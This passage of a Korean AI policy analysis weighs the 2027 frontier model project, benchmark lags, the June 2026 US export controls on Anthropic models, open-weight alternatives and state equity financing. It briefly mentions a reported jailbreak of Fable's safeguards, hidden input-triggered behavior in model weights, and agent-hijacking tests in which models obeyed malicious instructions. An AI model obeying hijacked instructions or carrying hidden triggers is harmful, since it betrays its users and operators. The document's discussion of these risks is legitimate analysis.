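The index also leaves out Korean-language ability, which a Korean buyer may care about. Artificial Analysis describes it as mainly a test of English text, divided equally among knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and measures Korean and other languages separately. A model can also score higher by admitting ignorance more often rather than by knowing more, which is a real improvement but not one that most people associate with the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026) reports that the new model improved greatly on a test of factual reliability because it attempted 41% of the questions, down from its predecessor's 92%, while its share of correct answers stayed at 19%.

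### The gap in months

A gap in points becomes a gap in time by asking when the leaders first reached the follower's score. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models when it came out in April 2025, has an estimated score of 31 on the August 2026 version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4 vs. o3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 63 less than 16 months later. The best score therefore rose by about two points a month, which gives

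lag in months ≈ (63 − Korean score) ÷ 2

By this measure, Motif 3 is eight months behind the United States, Solar Pro 4 is ten or eleven months behind, and K-EXAONE 2.0, which only matches o3, is sixteen months behind. In mid-November, three months after Motif 3 scored 47, Um was still giving that as Korea's best score. If no better Korean model had appeared by then, the lag had grown to about eleven months.

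The lag behind China's open-weight models was shorter. In late April 2026, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro were tied as the best open-weight models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). MiMo V2.5 Pro scores 43 on the August version, so Motif 3 would probably have led the open-weight models in April. Kimi K3 reached 57 on 16 July. Chinese developers therefore passed Motif 3's level between late April and mid-July, one to four months before Motif did. By mid-November the lag had grown to four to seven months.

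All these estimates assume steady progress, and the one for o3 starts from an estimated score, so an error of two or three months would not be surprising. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index and publishes an uncertainty range for each score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 with a range of 147 to 156. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, scores 156 with a range of 153 to 164. The ranges overlap even though the models were released eight months apart. It is reasonable to say that Korea is eight months behind, but showing that it has cut the gap from eight months to six would need better evidence than one composite score.

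### A model that arrives a year late

If the frontier project delivered a model in 2028 that only matched the best model of early 2027, when the work is due to begin, it would not be a frontier model. It could still meet the 95% target on a saturated test while missing it on a hard one. It would probably not rank in the top ten. It would be close to China's best model only if Chinese models had also fallen about a year behind the frontier. In August they were three points behind the American leader, or about six weeks of progress at the recent pace.

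Solar Pro 4 beat o3 by 42 points to 31 about sixteen months after o3 came out. By November, Solar Pro 4 was below average even for its price.

Such a model would still be useful. Ryu argued that a model near the Chinese level could solve a great many problems, and a better model released elsewhere would not reduce that ability. A model that can process insurance claims reliably in 2027 can still do so in 2028. Bae, however, told the Assembly that Korea needs frontier AI to meet cybersecurity threats and to tackle problems that nobody could solve before, and a year's delay removes much of a model's value for those purposes. A defender with last year's model may face attackers with this year's, and newer models elsewhere may already have solved the problems that were open when the project began.

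In Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs the Center for AI, Data and Policy at Gachon University, says the government must first define what the model should achieve and how long development will take. Choi notes that the foundation model contest was also meant to produce a frontier model when it began, but "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different." A few days later, 유 (2026), in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, complained that the ministry had announced a top-tier goal while the selection criteria and the form of support remained unclear.

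The closest thing to a reply to Choi is an earlier remark by Ryu, who said at the October briefing that the ministry was asking experts how to state a goal that the public would accept as worth the money. Bae's definition, given a few days later, included no test or date. In November Um said that the government and companies agreed that bolder investment was needed but were still discussing what to support and how.

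Choi's objection is sound, but a fixed score would not answer it well, because a developer could reach that score after it had stopped indicating a frontier model. The ministry could instead promise a maximum lag, such as six months behind the best Chinese open-weight model, measured on an independent index in use on a stated delivery date. That target would move with the frontier, and outsiders could check whether the project had met it.

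## Why a country might want its own frontier model

Korean officials defend the frontier project mainly as a matter of control. Bae called frontier AI a national strategic asset that Korea must secure, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보*, and President Lee used the same term in the budget speech. A strategic asset, in this sense, is something a country holds for itself because it may be unable to buy it when it needs it most. Official statements from 2026 add up to an argument in four steps:

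1. The most capable models now matter for national security and for science.
2. The companies that own these models, or the governments that regulate those companies, can withhold them.
3. Models that anyone can download are not a good enough substitute.
4. Korea therefore needs a frontier model of its own.

The fourth step follows from the first three only if Korea can build such a model at a tolerable price and the model is less exposed to foreign decisions than the services it replaces.

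### What Mythos showed

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner did not intend, such as hand over data or run the outsider's commands. To find one, a researcher reads the code, guesses which unusual input would break one of the programmer's assumptions, and tests the guess. Turning the flaw into a working attack takes more skill. Few people could do this well against heavily tested software, which gave everyone else some protection.

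In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a preview version of Claude Mythos could do much of this work by itself. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model gained this ability through general improvements in coding and reasoning, without being trained specifically to find flaws.

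Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave vetted organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. A list of unknown flaws is equally useful to attackers and defenders, but defenders have to fix every flaw while an attacker needs only one. Late access is therefore dangerous for a country's defenders, and this danger is the best evidence for the government's first step.

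Seoul responded by seeking access, and in May the science ministry joined OpenAI's trusted-access program for governments. By 12 June the ministry's Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) had begun testing OpenAI's cybersecurity model (이데일리, 2026, *KISA, GPT-5.5 사이버 테스트…AI 보안 대응 산업화 시동*). Early in June, KISA, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics also obtained Mythos through Project Glasswing (Nam, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*), but they had it for less than two weeks.

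Bae also made a scientific case for a national model to the Assembly (서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다*). This case is weaker, because a country can benefit from a new proof or drug without owning the model that helped produce it, and Korean scientists can rent the same models as everyone else. Ownership matters for science only if suppliers stop renting out their models, or if the first country to make a discovery can keep the profits.

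### Eighteen days in June

Congress has passed no law requiring a license to release an AI model, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare, describes a de facto licensing system. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which the government may review a model for up to 30 days, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement (HSF Kramer, 2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two best models.

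According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. The order required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for all customers, including Americans. The models were Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations could use, and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards that the company had released to the public.

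The letter did not specify the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Nam cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials instead feared a China-linked group had gained access. In Seoul, a science ministry official said the government was still verifying the facts and discussing a response with the Office of National Security.

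Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of organizations, according to the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request. The department dropped the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, according to 한 (2026) in *美정부, 앤트로픽 첨단 AI '미토스5' 수출통제 해제*. On 1 July, 안 found that the Korean participants in Project Glasswing still had no word on when their access would resume.

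OpenAI received approval for a broad release of GPT-5.6 a week later. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but has not published it, according to Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress). Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that one president can now decide in secret which models are released, when, and who gets them first. Foreign customers have even less say in these decisions than American ones.

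The second step of the government's argument is therefore sound. Washington can cut off a model within hours and without a public explanation, and it has done so. But the June episode only weakly supports the conclusion that Korea needs its own model. The order left all of Anthropic's other models available, including Claude Opus 4.7, which had come out in April. A Korean model would have had to be less than about two months behind the frontier to be better than those, and in August Korea's best was about eight months behind. A national model would be much more useful if Washington cut off every recent American model, which has not happened yet.

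### A widening gap

Bae expects governments to tighten their control of frontier models. At a press conference on 20 July, he described the models as "almost like nuclear weapons" (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). The comparison fits how governments have begun to behave, but it fits the technology less well. Companies rent frontier models to millions of people and replace them within months, unlike warheads, which keep their value for decades.

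On 29 September Bae based the case on national standing, writing that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI "could become far wider than it is today" (Nam). This could happen if developers use their best models to build the next ones, so that any lead keeps growing. If they also keep the best models for themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos, customers elsewhere fall behind too.

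Han Dong-hoon replied the next day that Korea lacked a strategy. He questioned why the government suddenly needed a second program, but did not dispute the danger. The government has a partial answer, because Mythos and the June withdrawal both came after the contest began. But export controls on models were not a complete surprise. Ha Jung-woo, a former senior presidential secretary for AI, wrote in June that people had already worried about them. Han is right that a plan made in 2025 could have allowed for them.

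Japan, Britain, Canada and EU countries are also investing in domestic models and computing to reduce their reliance on foreign suppliers, according to Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*. Bae said in July that many countries in the EU, the Middle East and Southeast Asia would rather work with Korea than with the United States or China, because they see Korea as an equal partner, as 서 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과*. He acknowledged that serving them would require more data in their languages. Their interest in cooperation doesn't mean they will buy Korean models, and a country that wants to avoid depending on the United States may not want to depend on Korea either.

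### Buying access instead

Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, offered Nam an alternative two days after the cut-off. Lim argued that no advanced model can run without semiconductors, so Korea should use its strength in chipmaking to become a partner that Washington trusts with its best AI. Korea could also sign long contracts and use several suppliers. Renting models would cost far less than 4.7 trillion won in the short run, and Korea would always have the newest one.

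A contract with a supplier doesn't bind the supplier's government. Anthropic was a willing supplier in June, but it obeyed the US order the same day, though it objected publicly. Buying from OpenAI and Google as well would help if one company failed or raised its prices, but all three are subject to the same government. Protection against such an order would have to come from an agreement between governments. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished US framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

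Korea's chips give it some leverage, but its memory makers earn much of their income from the American AI industry, so a threat to withhold supplies would hurt Korea immediately. Lim also expects Washington to demand very strict cybersecurity from any country it trusts, which Korea would have to pay for whether or not it built a model.

Korea can build domestic capability while continuing international cooperation, as Ha argued it should. A buyer with a tolerable alternative is also in a better position to negotiate. Keeping access to American models will probably do more for cyber defense in 2027 than a project that only starts in March of that year. The project makes more sense as insurance for later years.

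### Adapting models that anyone can download

An open-weight model avoids the problem that arose in June. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that publication ends the developer's control. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy running on a server in Korea. Bae said in July that Korean industry already uses Chinese open-weight models, even though much of the public uses American services.

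These models are also better than Korea's. Bae cited Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which Korea can already download, as evidence that a developer could challenge the frontier at relatively low cost, and concluded that Korea should try too. Vice Minister Ryu's target for the frontier project is a model close behind the Chinese open ones. Even if the project meets that target, Korea could end up with a slightly weaker model than it can already get for free, so performance alone would not justify the spending.

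The government's main reply is that future models may not be open. Bae warned that the United States had moved from open models toward closed ones and that China might follow. Three weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a return to open models (ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026)). Meta released a small one and planned to publish the weights of its best model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks, according to iNews24. This return weakens Bae's description of the American market, but it also shows how quickly a supplier can change its policy. Meta had given up open models only the year before, when its own fell short of expectations.

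Korea could hedge cheaply by storing every strong open-weight model as it appears. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If Chinese releases stopped, the newest stored model would start about six weeks behind the frontier, going by the August scores, and fall another month behind every month. If Korean models kept their lag of eight months, they would overtake the stored model after

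8 − 1.5 = 6.5 months

In practice it would probably take longer, because Korean developers borrow designs and data from the same open releases and would slow down without them. Storage is therefore enough for an interruption of half a year or more, and it costs almost nothing. The most persuasive reason for the project is that storage would not be enough if open releases ended permanently, because Korea would then need people and machines that could train a competitive model from scratch.

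A country may also distrust a foreign model because nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behavior triggered by a particular input. The risk is small if the model summarizes contracts for a company, but much more serious if it guards a power grid. A model that Koreans trained from scratch would reduce this risk but not remove it, since outside training data can also carry hidden instructions.

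The price argument is weaker. Bae asked whether Koreans could keep using AI services if prices rose 20-fold or 100-fold. If a supplier raised prices that much, its customers would switch to companies hosting open-weight models for any task those models can do. Only work that needs the best closed models would be exposed to the increase, and a Korean model several months behind could not do that work either.

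### Building only specialized models

Korea could also build smaller models for the tasks where dependence is most dangerous. Within days of the June cut-off, Korean security firms set out to build their own "AI shield" (윤 (2026), in *미국산 AI 차단에 날벼락"…韓 보안 진영, 독자 'AI 방패' 만든다[미토스 수출통제②]*). Bae announced a government version on 16 July at a policy briefing chaired by President Lee.

The ministry plans to train existing Korean models further on security data and examples of vulnerabilities. Lee Gyu-lee reports that public bodies are to start using the result before the end of 2026, and that the government will consider extending it to private companies late in the year or early in 2027. Lee Seong-yeob writes in a column that the intended work includes analyzing malicious software, finding vulnerabilities, assessing threats and responding to break-ins. He advises the ministry to decide which parts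 can share a general Korean model and which need separate training and a closed model. The choice matters because a published model that is good at finding vulnerabilities would also help attackers.

This approach is much cheaper. Bae said in July that Korean developers were each receiving support worth roughly 500 to 735 GPUs, compared with about 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips for a model in the class of Mythos. In the post where he warned of a widening gap, he also wrote that industry does not always need a huge frontier model and should choose AI for its cost, speed, security and fit with the work.

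However, Bae told the Assembly on 23 October that, for security, Korea needed to develop a frontier model as well as a specialized one (이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프런티어 모델 개발 필요성도 있다"…AI 해킹 대응·부처 협력 강화*). The history of Mythos supports him, because its skill at finding flaws came from general ability in coding and reasoning. Further training on security examples can bring out such ability in a weaker model but cannot fully replace it. A specialized Korean model will probably catch many familiar kinds of flaw but miss the subtle ones that Mythos alarmed people by finding.

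Much of the daily work of defense, though, involves familiar kinds of flaws. Anthropic said in its June statement that defenders used other models every day for the sort of task in the disputed demonstration. Public bodies could also test the government's case by running the security model and the best American model they can get on the same code. The number of serious flaws that only the American model finds would show how much a frontier model adds. The ministry could have this result before it chooses a lead developer in February.

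### Paying for use instead of development

Some of the gains from AI do not depend on who built it. A hospital that uses AI to shorten its paperwork benefits equally whether the model is Korean, American or Chinese. According to government figures cited by Lee Seong-yeob, about 23 million people in Korea use generative AI, while roughly one person in three still does not use AI. Critics can reasonably argue that money spent on public services, training people and reorganizing work would pay off sooner and with less risk than competing with much richer companies.

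Divided among 23 million users, US$3.5 billion is only about $152 each, enough for seven and a half months of a $20 monthly subscription. After that, Korea would have to pay again and would still own nothing. The frontier project also takes only about 28% of the government's proposed AI spending for 2027, and the rest goes to other things, including the use of AI.

Still, companies and agencies will not automatically adopt a stronger model. In a post at the end of September, Bae wrote that many Korean workplaces still chose Chinese open-weight models, and that the contest should now aim for AI that people choose to use rather than a few more benchmark points (서). The same standard applies to the frontier project, since a national model that few companies or agencies used would give Korea little protection in a cut-off. The others would have to move their software and retrain their staff during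 the emergency.

### The remaining dependence on American chips

The plan replaces American suppliers of AI models with another American company, Nvidia, which designs the 10,000 chips Korea's government wants. The US government can apply export controls to chips as well as to models. If it decided to deny Korea frontier AI altogether, it could stop the chips before they shipped.

Relying on imported chips would leave Korea less exposed than relying on a closed foreign model. A customer of a closed model needs the supplier's continuing permission, and in June that permission ended in one evening. Chips already in a Korean data center would keep working if relations deteriorated, apart from spare parts and software updates, and so would a model trained on them. Korea would be vulnerable mainly when it bought the chips and when it replaced them a few years later. But a frontier model needs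 regular successors, and under the present plan Korea would need Washington's consent to buy the chips for each new generation.

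## Two separate programs from 2027

In 2027 the science ministry intends to run two model programs at the same time. The frontier project is meant to produce the most capable model Korea can build, for cybersecurity and difficult scientific problems. The foundation model contest will continue and is meant to spread Korean AI through industry and public services. Bae described this split to the Assembly on 6 October, ZDNet Korea reported. His examples of frontier work included fusion research, finding drug candidates and designing new materials.

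| | Frontier project | Foundation model contest |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A model close behind China's best | 95% of the performance of recent leading models, and wider use in industry and public services |
| Public money | About 4.7 trillion won in 2027 | About 40 billion won per team for six months of chips, plus data and hiring support |
| GPUs | 10,000 of the Vera Rubin class | About 1,000 B200s per team |
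| Form of support | Equity, with a private match | Chips, data and grants, with no ownership share |
| Participants | A lead developer chosen by open tender | LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, then two finalists |
| Timetable | Selection in February 2027 at the earliest, work from March | Evaluation in mid-February 2027, support until the end of the year |

"Recent" here means released within the previous six months (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*), so the contest's target also rises as the frontier advances.

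In August, 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, quoted the chip rental figure from Choi Dong-won, the ministry's director for AI infrastructure. If the two finalists keep the same number of chips at the same price from March to December 2027, the rent will come to about 133 billion won, less than 3% of the state's planned investment in the frontier project.

Officials have used "two tracks" in two senses. Bae means the frontier project and the contest. According to Jie (2026), in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*, Ryu told reporters on 2 October that the ministry would raise its development goal to frontier models and move industrial deployment into a separate new track. 박 adds that ministries were discussing a program to apply specialized versions of the contest's models in particular industries. Since 2027 is the contest's last year, the two accounts are probably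 compatible, with the contest finishing as planned and the deployment program taking over its models.

### How one program became two

The ministry began to doubt the contest's format in the spring. After the Mythos preview, it consulted companies and experts until mid-June. On 18 August, while announcing the contest's second results, Ryu said that the existing support and format were not enough to catch up with the best models and promised a complete review, according to 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] AI지원 韓中日 다른 접근..."더 줄까"에서 벗어나야*.

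The ministry first considered giving the frontier work to the two finalists, which would have turned the contest into a qualifying round for a much larger prize. It dropped the idea, partly because it feared seeming to favor them, but the public heard little about this until October. In late September, 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) reported that the government, after spending 200 billion won on the contest, was considering expanding it into frontier development. Other reports that week said the contest was heading for abolition. Bae replied on Facebook that it would continue and that Korea did not have to choose between the contest and the frontier project.

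At the 2 October briefing, which was meant to clear this up, Ryu called frontier development completely new but also described it as the contest's own goal raised to a higher level, and reporters kept asking the same questions. ZDNet Korea reported that the ministry issued a written clarification that night, saying the frontier project was a separate new program that would neither stop nor replace the contest. The ministry blamed the confusion on its attempt to explain that the two would still be connected. Some articles published on 5 October still describe a reorganized contest, so accounts of the plan from that week disagree.

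### What the finalists can do in 2027

In its clarification, the ministry promised the two finalists the fourth round of support in the original plan, including chips. They may also apply for the frontier project or join the deployment track. Neither finalist gets a place in the frontier project automatically, and companies that never entered the contest can compete for it on what Ryu called fair terms.

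The size and form of the fourth round are less certain. At the briefing, Ryu said the ministry was still deciding whether to support the finalists as planned or in a new way, 안 reports. The clarification a few hours later confirmed that support would continue but did not set an amount. Ryu was also considering an incentive or some priority for finalists that bid for the frontier money. He said the companies' expectations were reasonable, but that the ministry should not distort the allocation of resources to meet them. An advantage for finalists would also be hard to justify to an outside company with better technology.

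If one of the finalists won the 10,000 new chips, it would hardly need another 1,000 older ones. If it then left the contest, only one team would remain, and the ministry could save the money, bring back the third team or give the remaining finalist more chips. That choice would affect how seriously the losing bidders took the second program.

The timetable makes planning harder for all three teams. The ministry intended to open the frontier tender as soon as the budget passed in December, about two months before it names the finalists. An AI industry expert who had judged the contest told 이 that launching a new program before the old one's final evaluation was bound to confuse the participants. The overlap also strains staffing, because the people best able to write a credible frontier bid are probably the same people finishing the contest model.

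### The public chatbot is a third program

AI for Everyone (*modu-ui AI*) is a free chatbot for the whole population. Consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT run the program, which pays for a service and does not develop a new foundation model. Lee Seong-yeob wrote in an August column that the contest makes the AI's brain, while AI for Everyone turns such brains into something people can use.

The ministry wants the chatbot to become an agent for public services. If someone asked which government benefits they qualify for, the agent would find the necessary documents and eventually submit the application. Six consortia competed, and the ministry planned to choose two or three, provide 512 B200 chips and pay the service's running costs from 2027. Kakao and KT, which the ministry had rejected at the start of the frontier AI contest, returned as distributors of AI. SK Telecom takes part in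 both programs.

The rules also create customers for the contest's models. Lee Seong-yeob writes that at least half of the AI used in the service must come from Korean models that meet the contest's standard, and that a company with its own model must use other Korean companies' models for at least 30%. *모두의 AI, 통신·AI·클라우드·플랫폼 참전한다…탐색전 치열* (박, 2026) instead describes a requirement to use two Korean models for at least 80% of the service, which is probably the sum of the same two shares. The quota gives developers real users and feedback. But adoption under the quota isn't evidence that the contest has met Bae's newer goal of making AI that people choose, because operators must use Korean models even if they prefer others.

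### The case for keeping both

The most practical reason for two programs is that a large model costs more to run. A model with 150 billion active parameters needs about ten times as much computing per token as Solar Open 2 and will usually respond more slowly on the same chips. Its extra ability may not help with routine work.

Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, argued in a September column that many tasks do not need the best and most expensive model, and that users increasingly send each task to whichever model suits it. The column cites OpenAI as an example of what happens when everyone wants the best model. The company could not meet demand for GPT-6 Astra in September, so it closed its $200 monthly plan to new subscribers for almost three weeks and reopened it with half the previous allowance.

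Smaller models also help with security because organizations can more easily run them on their own machines and keep their data there. Lee Seung-hyun wants government networks, banks and defense systems to have a Korean model in reserve in case a foreign supplier cuts them off, and wants public contracts to require that users can switch models. A reserve model has to be good enough to keep essential services running, which is much easier than matching frontier models.

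LG, SK Telecom and Upstage committed researchers to a program that promised the winners support until the end of 2027. If the ministry withdrew that support a few months early, companies would have good reason to doubt its promises in the frontier tender, where it is asking for far more of their own money. Keeping the promise is cheap, at roughly 133 billion won in chip rental.

Bae also expects the contest to supply people, methods and experience to the frontier project, and the frontier project's discoveries to spread back to the rest of Korean AI. The first is plausible, because few other people in Korea have trained models of this size. The second depends on the lead developer sharing what it learns, and a company with private investors to repay will want to keep its most valuable methods secret. The ministry would need to require sharing in the investment contract.

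### Objections to the split

Lee Seong-yeob doubts that the division of roles would last once Korea had a frontier model. He told Lee Gyu-lee of The Korea Times that companies and public institutions would probably use that model instead of the contest's models. He questioned whether Korea should continue the contest merely to follow the existing policy. In his August column, he had proposed a single continuous project in which the contest would develop into the frontier effort, and had asked whether another elimination round was still the best format.

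The usual reply, that industry will always need cheaper models, only partly answers him, because developers often make small models by training them on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. A successful frontier project could therefore supply both the strongest Korean model and the best small ones, leaving a separate small-model program with little to do.

Lee Seong-yeob's argument is much stronger against a successor to the contest in 2028 than against finishing the present one. The contest's support ends in December 2027, at most ten months after the frontier project starts, and for most of that period there will be no Korean frontier model for anyone to prefer.

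Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned against paying twice for datasets and other resources, and suggested that the government consider upgrading existing models. The contest's data budget is small. According to Lee Seong-yeob's column, it includes 10 billion won for jointly purchased copyrighted works and 3 billion to 5 billion won a year for building and processing data. Even if each of the three teams receives that annual amount, the total is at most 25 billion won, about 3% of the frontier project's 800 billion won data budget.

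Data is also the easiest resource to share, because a second copy costs almost nothing, but the license has to allow it. If a publisher sells its books for use in the contest only, the frontier developer will have to buy them again. The ministry could avoid this by negotiating rights for both programs, which would also let the finalists benefit from the much larger purchase. It has to do so before signing the contracts, because a publisher that has already sold one license has little reason to give away a second.

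The lawmaker Han Jun-ho made a broader complaint on 6 October, calling on the ministry to prevent duplication of GPUs and budgets, according to a ZDNet Korea headline. The duplication of chips hardly matters, since the finalists' roughly 2,000 B200s would add little to the frontier project. Researchers are harder to share than chips or data, and any duplication of their work would be more serious.

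### A hospital's choice

To test the split, suppose a hospital wants AI to draft 200 discharge summaries a day from doctors' notes while keeping patient records on its own machines. It can tune a small model with 27 billion parameters or install a frontier model with a trillion.

At one byte per parameter, the small model takes up 27 gigabytes and fits on one B200, which has about 180 gigabytes of memory. The large one takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least six B200s. The ministry estimates that renting each chip costs 80 million won a year, so the large model costs at least 400 million won more per year than the small one.

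To justify that, the better model has to save doctors' time. If a doctor's hour costs 100,000 won and correcting a poor draft takes ten minutes, each avoided correction saves about 16,700 won. With 73,000 summaries a year, the break-even point is

400,000,000 ÷ (73,000 × 16,700) ≈ 0.33

The frontier model would have to avoid a correction in a third of all summaries. A well-tuned small model is unlikely to be that much worse at such a routine task, so the hospital should choose the small one.

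The answer changes if the hospital is willing to send its records to a shared service. If a hundred hospitals used the same six chips, each would pay about 5 million won a year, and even a slight improvement in accuracy would be worth the price. Lee Seong-yeob's prediction therefore seems right for customers that can share a service but wrong for many that must keep their data in-house. The hospital might also want a frontier model for other work, such as checking its software for vulnerabilities, where one missed flaw could cost more than a year of chip rental.

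The example supports small models in general more than it supports the contest. At one byte per parameter, Solar Open 2 needs at least two B200s, A.X K2 needs four and K-EXAONE 2.0 needs five, nearly as many as the trillion-parameter model. The hospital could instead download Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which runs on one chip and scored higher than all three on the Artificial Analysis index in August. A Korean model might still write better summaries in Korean.

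Security could also decide the matter. Lee Seung-hyun cites a 2025 US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions in agent-hijacking tests. Those models are older and come from a different Chinese developer than Qwen, but a hospital whose AI reads emails and referral letters from outside would have reason to test Qwen for the same weakness.

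The contest's two goals conflict here, because chasing 95% of the leaders' performance encourages teams to build very large models, while many of the industrial users Bae wants to reach need small ones. Awarding points in the third stage for low running costs, or for results on a single server, would give the teams a reason to build what the hospital needs.

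## State equity and private capital

In the frontier project, the state will own part of the company it funds, whereas the foundation model contest gives teams chips and data without taking a share in what they build. As a part owner, the state stands to profit if the model succeeds and to lose money if it fails. It may also have a say in running the company, depending on how many shares it holds and what rights they carry.

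### Grants, loans, purchases and shares

With a grant (*chulyeon*), the state funds a project without taking a stake in it. The state loses its money if the project fails, and the developer keeps any profit. A borrower has to repay a loan with interest whether or not the model succeeds. If the borrower goes bankrupt, the lender can lose money but collects before shareholders do. Under a purchase contract, the state pays for a finished product or service. If it pays only on delivery, the developer bears the cost of failure and keeps any profit.

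In an equity investment (*chulja*), the state buys shares in a company. It has no right to repayment, but it owns part of the company, whatever that turns out to be worth.

Suppose the state and private investors each put in 4.7 trillion won, and five years later the company's assets are worth either 3 trillion or 20 trillion won. The table shows what each side would then hold, in trillion won. The loan carries 4% annual interest, due at the end of the five years.

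| Form of the state's money | State, if worth 3 | Private investors, if worth 3 | State, if worth 20 | Private investors, if worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Loan | 3.0 | 0 | 5.7 | 14.3 |
| Equity, half the shares | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Equity is the state's best choice only if the company does well. Otherwise, a loan protects the state better, but a developer with little revenue in its first years would struggle to pay interest. Private investors do best when the state gives a grant, so the switch to equity makes the project less attractive to them just as the ministry is asking them for trillions of won.

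The table assumes that all shares carry the same rights. Investors often negotiate a preference, which entitles them to recover their money before other shareholders receive anything. If the private investors had one here, they would take the whole 3 trillion won in the bad case and the state would get nothing, as it would with a grant.

The ministry chose equity partly to avoid favoring particular firms, but equity helps with that only if the state pays a fair price. If the state pays 4.7 trillion won for shares worth 3 trillion, it gives the other owners 1.7 trillion won in a form that is harder for the public to see than a grant.

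Outside this project, the government's 2027 research budget also introduces equity-style funding, which is meant to let the government recover the money it invests and reinvest it, according to 정 (2026), in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*.

### From the budget to the investment

The state needs a legal way to put the money into a company. The Future Response Fund has five accounts, and the one for economic growth can make grants, loans and equity investments, 이 reported in October, when the law creating the fund was still a draft. The Assembly passed that law on 2 December by 158 votes to 95, with nine abstentions, according to 이데일리's *[속보]미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026). The budget itself passed by a much wider margin.

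The next step is the tender. Because the state is buying shares, the project must also pass a financial review at the Korea Development Bank (KDB), a state-owned bank that finances industrial policy. The ministry has not said what the review will cover. In such a review, a bank would normally examine the business plan, the price of the shares, the partners' ability to pay, and how the state could later sell its shares.

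According to 안, Ryu warned at the October briefing that reviewing an investment of about 5 trillion won would take considerable time. The ministry still wants to choose a developer as early as February, two to three months after the budget vote, and to start development soon afterward. Settling the price and the shareholders' rights before naming a winner would be wise, because a company that knows it has won has little reason to make concessions.

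After the review, the state would invest and the private partners would add their money. Investors often limit their risk by paying in stages, as the company meets targets. Staged payments would protect the state less than usual here, because 82% of the budget is for chips, which the developer needs before it has a model to test.

### What remains open

The ministry has not decided whether to use a special purpose company (SPC) or some other form of investment. If the state bought shares in an established company such as SK Telecom, its return would depend mostly on phone subscriptions. An SPC would hold only the project's chips, data and model. Several companies could join it, and none would normally lose more than it invested. But a new SPC would have no employees, so the partners would have to transfer or lend their researchers and license their existing technology.

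An SPC also creates a conflict over the price of using the model. Its private owners would probably want to use the model in their own products. If the SPC lets them do so cheaply, they keep all the resulting profit, even though the state owns part of the SPC. To prevent this, the investment contract would have to require a market price or give the state a royalty on the partners' sales.

The ministry has not settled whether the state will contribute cash or GPUs. Nam describes an investment that would "provide" 10,000 GPUs, which fits either arrangement. If the state contributes cash, the developer bears the risk that chip prices rise before it buys. If the state buys the chips and exchanges them for shares, the state bears that risk, and the partners must agree on what the chips are worth. The state could also keep the chips and lend them to the developer. It could then pass them to universities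 or another company if the developer failed, but most of the 4.7 trillion won would no longer buy shares.

Ryu said the ministry had not yet seriously examined whether to admit foreign investors. They could bring money and experience, but the project is meant to make Korea less exposed to foreign decisions. A small foreign stake without special rights would do little harm to that aim, but a foreign investor that could block the company's decisions or obtain the model's weights would undermine it.

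Voting rights are undecided too, and they depend partly on how much the private side contributes.

### How much private money

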